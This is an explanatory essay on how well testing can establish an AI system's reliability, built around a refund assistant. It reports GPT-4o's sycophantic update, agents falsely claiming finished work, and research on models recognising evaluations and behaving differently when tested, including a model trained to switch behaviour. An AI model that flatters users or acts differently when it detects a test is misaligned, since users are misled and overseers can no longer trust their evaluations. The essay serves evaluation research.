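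In other tests, paraphrasing had little overall effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, checked 50 cases in their original wording and in a paraphrase. In one group of tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. Because these are overall rates, the change from 36% to 34% could mean that one case improved, or that ten improved and nine got worse.

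### Is the scoring to blame?

Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may come from how researchers mark answers. If the correct answer is "B" and a model writes out the text of option B, a rigid marking program may count this as wrong. A new prompt can therefore change the form of an answer and make a model look unreliable even though the answer is still correct.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. With standard automatic scoring, the accuracy of the Gemma-2 model on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. Four open models also kept much the same ranking from one prompt to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. (A correlation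 of 1 would mean that the ranking never changed.)

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) is consistent with this. Giving credit for paraphrased answers reduced the score gaps it studied by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one family of tests and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on another.

A language model may also be an unreliable judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that such judges often gave different verdicts when researchers reworded the judges' instructions. Human annotators rated the wordings' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so small differences in meaning may explain some of the disagreement.

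The clearest evidence that some sensitivity to the prompt remains comes from human marking in a study by Hua and colleagues. People marked answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, with one model per test. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong across 12 prompts. For the other 27%, the prompt affected whether the answer was correct. That share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

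Hua and colleagues give strong evidence for a claim that is mostly about averages. But an average can stay steady while individual answers change, and a customer needs the right answer to one request. Rigid scoring is also less of a concern for refunds, because the shop's database records whether the money was paid, whatever words the assistant used.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

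OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

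The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without any retraining. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

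### Later versions and changed prompts

Newer models can also change sharply from one version to the next. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked 20 models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample on the "accept" side. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for only 12%. On a random sample of 183 submissions, the share fell by 52 percentage points. Ordinary variation between runs cannot explain this drop, because when Guo ran each of these two models again on the main sample, only one paper's rating changed sides.

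The newer version was not clearly better or worse. In the main sample, 31% of human reviews favoured acceptance. The older version was much more generous than the human reviewers, and the newer one was much stricter. The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers. Switching versions would therefore have changed less for a conference that used the rankings than for one that accepted every paper rated 3 or higher.

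Part of the change was in the reviews themselves. Guo removed the scores and recommendations and asked an OpenAI model to rate the remaining text. The OpenAI model put 35% to 38% of the reviews by Opus 4.6 on the accept side, but only 1% of those by Opus 5.5. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

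Changing the system prompt affected the two versions differently. When a one-line prompt replaced the usual one, the older model's acceptance rate fell from 82% to 57%, while none of the newer model's 24 ratings changed. A shop that tests a new prompt on one version therefore cannot assume the same effect on the next. Guo's study is a preprint by one author and covers a single kind of task, but other researchers have also found large changes. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 transitions between generations of open models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 points on average, and nearly half of the transitions were for the worse.

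Even a small change in format could matter to the shop, because the software around the assistant is built to read commands in a fixed form. In a limited manual check of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. Scores that measure only average correctness can miss such problems.

Customers may not know when a system has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August runs of a Claude model under a name that Anthropic says always refers to the same weights and configuration. At a low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs.

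Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers an update would break. They looked at the models' confidence and at differences between the probabilities the old and new versions gave to the same text. Confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while the differences in probability more often helped with harder maths and code. No single signal worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped. Some signals were still good enough for a trial system that sent risky questions back to the old version. To use such a system, the shop would have to keep the old version running.

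### What a readable rule would change

People could foresee many of these failures if they could read the rule. An employee could notice the missing date check before the first 45-day-old claim arrived. A doctor who knew that a network relied on a hospital's metal token would not expect the network to work elsewhere. Before an update, engineers could compare the old and new rules and look for unintended changes.

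A readable rule could still be the wrong one. The models that Marx and colleagues compared were short lists of points for things such as age and earlier offences, and they still disagreed about many people. But people could see why the models disagreed and argue about which was fairer. In the epidemic example, a doctor who knows that patients are infectious for about five days can reject the model in which D is 10.

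Without a readable rule, the shop can write test claims for the missing cases, such as one with a receipt from 45 days ago. D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests of this kind. Researchers also try to tell rules apart by measuring a network's activations. With written tests, somebody has to think of the right ones. If each claim had only 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, and 10,000 past claims could cover at most 1% of them. Even a known risk can go untested. People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but had not included it in the tests required for a new version.

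## How much can a record of good outputs prove?

The shop cannot test every kind of claim, but it can estimate how often its assistant makes a wrong decision by testing a random sample. Suppose employees draw 1,000 requests at random from the past month, run each through the assistant once, and find that every decision was right. They then want to know how many of the next million decisions could be wrong.

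### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the assistant gets a randomly drawn request wrong. If n tests are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make a perfect record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

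| Clean tests | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The assistant's true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but the clean record cannot prove that it is. An assistant that got one request in 1,000 wrong would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A single mistake among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

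Checking the answers also takes time. An employee who needs two minutes to check each decision would take 1,000 hours to check 30,000 tests and 100,000 hours to check 3 million.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build flight controls met this problem decades ago, because they usually aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper bound on λ of about 3/t. Demonstrating the target rate would therefore take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take about 342 years, and the copies would have to meet different conditions for their hours to count separately.

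Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing software from the outside could not establish the reliability that life-critical systems need. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program that vote on each output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will rarely fail together. But separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often this happens takes about as long as testing the combined system.

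In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion. Someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing should give it about even odds of running another t hours without a failure. By the same reasoning, if the shop's only evidence is 1,000 correct decisions, it should give the next 1,000 about a 50% chance of all being correct.

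A refund assistant does not need to be as reliable as a flight control system. If the shop can accept one wrong decision in 10,000, it needs 30,000 error-free tests, which a large shop could run. But this calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, future requests resemble past ones, the assistant does not change and the grading is correct.

### Tests that pass or fail together

Suppose the employees produced their 1,000 tests by taking 50 real requests and rewording each in 20 ways. If the assistant always makes the same decision on all 20 versions of a request, they have run only 50 independent tests, and the bound is 3/50, or 6%.

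The versions usually agree only partly. A common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, so the bound is about 3%.

Failures can also cluster once the assistant is in use. An error rate of 0.3% could mean a few mistakes every day, or none for eleven months and then thousands in January, when people return Christmas presents without receipts. The average is the same, but the shop would find the second pattern much harder to deal with.

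### New customers, new versions and faulty grading

A change in customers can push the error rate far above the bound. Suppose claims with receipts more than 30 days old made up 0.1% of last month's requests to the assistant that checks only for a receipt and ignores the 30-day limit. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 37% chance of containing none of these claims, and then the assistant would pass every test. The bound of 0.3% would be correct for that month, since the true error rate was 0.1%. If the shop then starts keeping digital receipts for a year, such claims might grow to 10% of requests. The assistant would get all of them wrong, so its error rate would be 10%, or 33 times the bound.

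The shop can allow for some change of this kind. If no type of request becomes more than w times as common as it was among the requests the sample was drawn from, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of w, so the bound becomes 3w/n. Here w is 100, so the bound is 30%. But if a type of request never occurred before, no value of w covers it, and the clean record gives no limit on how often the assistant will get it wrong.

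A clean record also applies only to the version that produced it, because an update can cause errors in cases the old version got right. If the supplier updates the model every month and the shop can check 1,000 decisions a month, its upper bound on the current version's error rate will never fall below 0.3%, even after years without a mistake.

Finally, the people or programs that check the decisions can miss errors. If they notice only a share d of the wrong decisions, a clean record limits only the errors they would have noticed, so the bound on the total error rate is 3/(dn). If a checker misses half the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

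Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 passes that agents had received on professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam. They checked whether the saved work passed the benchmark's grader again, whether there was evidence that the agent had computed its answer, whether its claim to have finished was true, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 passes met all four conditions, and some of the others scored zero when graded again. The other 65 answers may still have been correct, because a correct answer could fail if the result varied between runs or the work could not be graded again. But counting all 84 as successes would overstate how well the agents performed.

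### How close each request came to failing

A test that records only "right" or "wrong" cannot show which of the correct decisions were close, but repeated sampling can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Such rare answers matter for a widely used system. If a model receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one a day on average.

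Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, sampled from this version, and corrected for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.1 and the original gives it with probability 0.0001. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth, of an occurrence. Fifty appearances in 500 samples then give an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, the correct value. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no such answer about 95% of the time.

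The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and a harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The shop would therefore also need to know how the probabilities vary across requests, including those it has not seen.

### Forecasting the worst request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set. A request's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The researchers convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises, and plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics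 of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points should often lie near a straight line, so the researchers extend the line to make their forecast.

A simplified version with two points shows how the risk grows. Suppose one refund request in 100 has at least a 0.001 (10⁻³) chance of a wrong refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01 (10⁻²) chance. As requests become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by a third. If this continues, one request in 10,000 will have a chance of at least 10^(−1.33), or about 5%. The figure is 13% for one in 100,000 and 26% for one in a million. The shop could estimate these risks from a test in which no answer was wrong.

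Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using generated requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

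In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

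The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests and contained the same kinds of request. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' chatbot messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

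They write that such errors can occur when the points stop following a straight line at some level of rarity, or when the test set lacks the kind of request that causes the worst failures. Suppose one request in 100 million is of a dangerous kind. A test with a million requests will probably contain none, while ten billion requests in real use will contain about 100. If the scores on common requests carry little information about those rare ones, no method of extending the line can help.

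Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They split a set of requests into a small test set and a large set that represents real use, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the small set to the large one. They use only adjustments that would lower a request's risk, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, the typical reduction for one small Qwen model was a factor of 3.3. The shop could use this approach only if it or its supplier could retrain the model and had examples of the dangerous requests to train on.

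### Estimating a one-in-a-billion output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate much smaller probabilities. They measured how often a small language model ranked a particular token highest on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They chose tokens that ranked highest between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

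Importance sampling worked best. It favoured inputs likely to produce the rare token and then corrected for that bias. This requires finding such inputs, which may be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

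For this reason, Wu and Hilton also developed methods that use the network's activations. Their main method records the activations for many ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations into a part that pushes towards the rare token and a remainder. It then combines every push with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, and they may not.

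Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, and the measure of error that Wu and Hilton used is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that people who need such an estimate do not have the true probabilities. They designed a measure of error that works for zero estimates and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

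They also introduced a method that approaches the rare outcome in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous steps have occurred. The method estimates each step by keeping the activations that come closest to producing the rare token and exploring around them. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the older methods on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tended to estimate too high. A shop that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a costly failure might prefer Wu and Hilton's method, even though it is less accurate overall.

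Both studies used models with one to four layers, inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and one-token outputs. A refund decision takes several steps and depends on what the customer writes, so the shop cannot yet use these methods to estimate how rare a disastrous refund is.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the system detects it and behaves differently. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the higher emissions outside testing.

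Language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. Given one test and one example of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may do better. The study measured only whether models can tell the difference, and a model that can may still behave the same way in both settings.

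*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the danger with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Visible guardrails always surrounded the safe bridge in tests, but were present only half the time in simulated use. A robust agent almost always avoided the lava in both settings, while a switching agent took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the robust agent failed in 0.009% and the switching agent in 0.008%. In simulated use, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the switching agent in 48.4%.

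A statistician who saw only the test results would have put the switching agent's failure rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence. The true rate in use was more than 3,000 times higher. A system doesn't need a strategy to produce such a result, since an agent that simply needed guardrails to find its way could also do well in the tests and fail later.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Santos-Grueiro's paper, published in February 2026, also contains a theorem about what such tests can establish. It has three assumptions:

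- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible systems include some that can act on signs that they are under test.
- At least two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, the evaluator cannot tell the two systems apart from their behaviour in the test. The probability of a recorded conversation depends on how likely the evaluator is to send each message, how likely the system is to give each reply, and which signs of testing are present. All of these are the same for both systems, so every possible record has the same probability under both. Repeating the test cannot help, because it only produces more records from the same distribution.

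The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because a test cannot distinguish between two systems that behave identically throughout it. The theorem does not cover how often training produces systems that behave well only when tested, which is what matters in practice.

Such systems might be rare, because behaving well everywhere seems a simpler rule to learn than behaving well only in tests. To counter this objection, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model on about 1,500 examples to give one label when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation and another when told that it was in use. On new requests with the same instructions, it gave the intended label every time. This shows that a language model can learn to switch, but the training directly rewarded switching. Ordinary training might produce switching far less often, or only in some circumstances.

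The model had also learned little about what an evaluation is. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave neither label in about two thirds of cases, and it gave the label for use in only one of the 1,440 reworded prompts that described real use. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

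The theorem also gives no reason to reject the rule of three for systems that do not adapt to being tested. Suppose the refund assistant treats a request the same way whether it comes from a tester or a customer. The shop still could not tell exactly which rule the assistant follows, because two assistants could differ on requests the shop never sampled. But if 1,000 randomly drawn requests produced no errors, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence, without knowing the rule, that the assistant gets at most 0.3% of similar requests wrong.

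Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use, which can help evaluators. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Let I be the amount of information, in natural-logarithm units, that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in. Then V ≤ √(2I). If I is 0.005, the probability of a wrong refund can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the system's observations give it no way to tell the settings apart, so its average behaviour must be the same in both.

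The shop could get close to that by auditing a random sample of real decisions after the assistant has made them, because the assistant cannot detect in advance which requests will be checked. But employees will find some mistakes only after customers have suffered from them, and they will learn nothing about how the assistant would behave in conditions that have not yet occurred. For example, an assistant that approves every refund once orders pass a certain number would have a clean record until orders passed that number.

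## Is a good record enough, or must someone see inside?

Suppose the refund assistant has made 30,000 audited decisions in the shop's home country without an error, and the shop now plans to open in a second country. Some managers think no better evidence is possible and want to use the assistant there from the first day. Others want someone to find out the reasons for its decisions before the shop uses it with new customers. Doctors and philosophers have had much the same argument about medical AI.

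### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. A record of results, preferably from randomised trials, justifies such treatments. These trials assign the drug at random, so if the treated patients do much better than the others, the drug is almost certainly the cause.

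Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

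Insisting on an explanation can also do harm. If an opaque program misses 5 cancers in 1,000 scans and a readable one misses 8, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss 3 more cancers.

Even in medicine, a good record justifies only limited trust. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and doctors keep watching for side effects afterwards. Similarly, a hospital should use an opaque program only for the kinds of decisions on which researchers have tested it, and should keep checking the program as patients and treatments change. Drugs are easier to test in one way, because next year's tablet will contain the same molecule as this year's, while a supplier can replace a program overnight.

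### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a version called computational reliabilism to medical AI. They argue that if a program reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, doctors are justified in believing its next result.

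The doctors still have to tell a reliable program from one that has been right by chance. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators that earlier work had proposed for computer simulations. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model, look at the program's past successes and failures, and ask experts. The shop could do the same by comparing the assistant's decisions with those of its staff, rewording requests, going through old complaints and consulting its most experienced employees.

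Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency could justify trust in an opaque system. To make such a system understandable, engineers often use a second program that shows which factors mattered. But users then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to follow as the first. This objection is serious when nobody checks the explanations, but weaker when people can test them by using them to predict what the system will do next. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about how far they reject transparency. They present reliabilism as a theory that does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

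Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a justified belief settles what to do. Even if a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, doctors may disagree about whether to give antibiotics immediately or wait for symptoms. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that several critics questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

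Every form of reliabilism has a more basic difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Each decision belongs to many classes. The assistant might be right on 99.9% of all refund claims, 98% of claims about gifts and 60% of claims about gifts from abroad. If a customer returns a gift from abroad, all three figures describe the process that decides her claim, and reliabilism alone does not determine which one to use. Durán and Jongsma give the real example of Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

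### Why people ask for reasons

The argument against relying on a good record is that nobody can tell why a system's decisions were correct without knowing its reasons. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a Stanford system that helped to diagnose tuberculosis and took into account the type of X-ray scanner used. If patients scanned on one type are more likely to have the disease, this information improves the system's results, but a doctor would not accept it as a reason for a diagnosis.

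The same article describes a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet many philosophers think a court should not convict any of them on that basis. The article concludes that fields such as law and medicine, where reasons are crucial, must not use opaque AI at all.

These examples support different conclusions. In the prison yard, the statistics are an excellent guide, because convicting everyone would give 99 correct verdicts. The objection to doing so is that a court owes each prisoner more than a statistic, and a customer may also deserve a reason for a refusal. Relying on the scanner is a shortcut, like relying on the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays, so it is a reason to doubt the predictions themselves.

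### The second country

Suppose the law in the new country lets customers return online purchases within 14 days of delivery, and the shop changes the return period in the assistant's policy from 30 days to 14. Customers there write in another language, and their receipts look different.

A manager who trusts records would run a new trial in the country, as a doctor would with a new group of patients. For the first few weeks, employees would decide every claim while the assistant only recorded what it would have done. If it made no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen claims, the rule of three would put its error rate there below 0.3%. At two minutes per claim, checking them would take about 33 hours. This is a good answer that doesn't require anyone to look inside, but it makes no use of the 30,000 decisions from home, and the shop would need a similar trial after every large change.

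Knowing how the assistant decides could tell the shop how much of the old record still counts. Suppose engineers discover that it compares the delivery date with the time limit written in the policy. The same method should work with a limit of 14 days, so the shop could concentrate its tests on the new language and receipts. If the assistant instead learned "30 days" from past claims and ignores the number in the policy, it could have made the same 30,000 correct decisions at home, but it will wrongly approve claims made between day 15 and day 30.

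The engineers could be wrong about the reasons, as the surgeons were about mastectomy, so the shop would still need to test their account. A claim on day 20 would distinguish the two rules at once. An employee could also have thought of that test without access to the network, so part of the value of looking inside is that it suggests which tests to run.

### People are opaque too

An employee who refuses a refund can give a reason, but it may not be what influenced her. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold AI to a standard that people cannot meet. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards. Even judges have wide discretion, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility.

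Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should give the kinds of reasons people give, such as which factors counted and how heavily, since nobody asks a judge to explain what her neurons did. They think more important decisions should meet a higher standard, whether a person or a machine makes them. They would allow a stricter standard for machines in some cases, for instance where AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

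In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, participants applied a double standard, demanding less transparency from people than from algorithms. The team's explanation, as reported by Young (2022), is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Even so, some differences might justify treating humans and AI systems differently. One is that human errors are familiar. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they can fail in ways nobody has seen before. A manager knows that employees may favour friends or lose patience with rude customers, but would not think to check whether an employee refuses every claim that contains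 a semicolon.

This is a strong reply about predicting behaviour. In Guo's study, Claude Opus became a much stricter reviewer from one version to another, so experience with a system can quickly become outdated. But Hill offers no measurements, and one of his main examples is a hypothetical AI that turns the universe into paper clips. The difference would also shrink if a company kept one model for many years, because staff would learn how it tends to behave.

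Another difference is that a manager can question an employee, though this reveals less about why the employee made a decision than it seems to. In a classic experiment, people waiting for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if she gave a reason, even if it was only that she had to make copies. Language models can also answer questions about their decisions, and their answers may be just as uninformative.

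Questioning is more useful for correcting mistakes. An employee who learns that she has been counting from the wrong date will usually remember it next week. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the correction lasts only if someone stores it or retrains the model.

Scale matters too, because every copy of a model shares its faults. Suppose each of 100 employees independently has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the new deadline. On average, five will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 20 will is less than one in a million. A single assistant with the same chance of misunderstanding has the same average error rate, but it has a 5% chance of deciding every affected claim wrongly.

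Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also affect millions, as when a supreme court interprets a law, and that such people should meet a higher standard too. That is a fair defence of their principle, but a shop that replaces 100 employees with one assistant still takes on a new risk. Employees who learn from the same faulty manual can also make the same mistake, and a shared fault in software is easier to correct once somebody finds it. Scale is therefore a strong reason to demand more evidence from an AI system than from one employee, but it does not show that the evidence has to come from inside the system.

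### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that state, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect its performance. Where applicable, the instructions must also help users interpret the output.

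Article 14 is about human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override a decision or stop the system. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. It does not set a numerical level for any of them. A bank's credit system might therefore need to keep its accuracy steady through several updates, but the article does not limit how many individual decisions may change from one version to the next.

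None of these articles requires anyone to trace the whole computation. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that Article 14 sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be or how to check it. They think a provider could satisfy a generous reading of the article with a picture highlighting the parts of the input that seemed important, even if it showed little about how the system reached its decision.

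The rules do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### What outsiders get to see

How well anyone can check a provider's claims depends on what the provider lets them see. Seth and Sankarapu use a scale of access in which each level allows more than the one before.

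| Level of access | What an outside examiner can use | What the shop might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("behavioural") | Requests and the system's replies | How often the assistant is wrong on the kinds of claim tested |
| Documents ("outside the box") | Also descriptions of the design, the training data and earlier tests | Whether the training data included claims from other countries |
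| Activations ("grey box") | Also the network's internal numbers, usually under a secrecy agreement | Whether the time limit in the policy seems to affect the computation |
| Full weights ("white box") | Also all the weights, the training data and the training process | Whether changing part of the network changes the decision |

A further level of access applies to governments that use legal powers to inspect systems, as in China. More access does not guarantee more understanding, because the examiner also needs methods for making sense of billions of weights.

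*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 most outside assessments of leading AI systems used only publicly available information and products. When developers gave outsiders more access, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Developers could also influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether the results were published.

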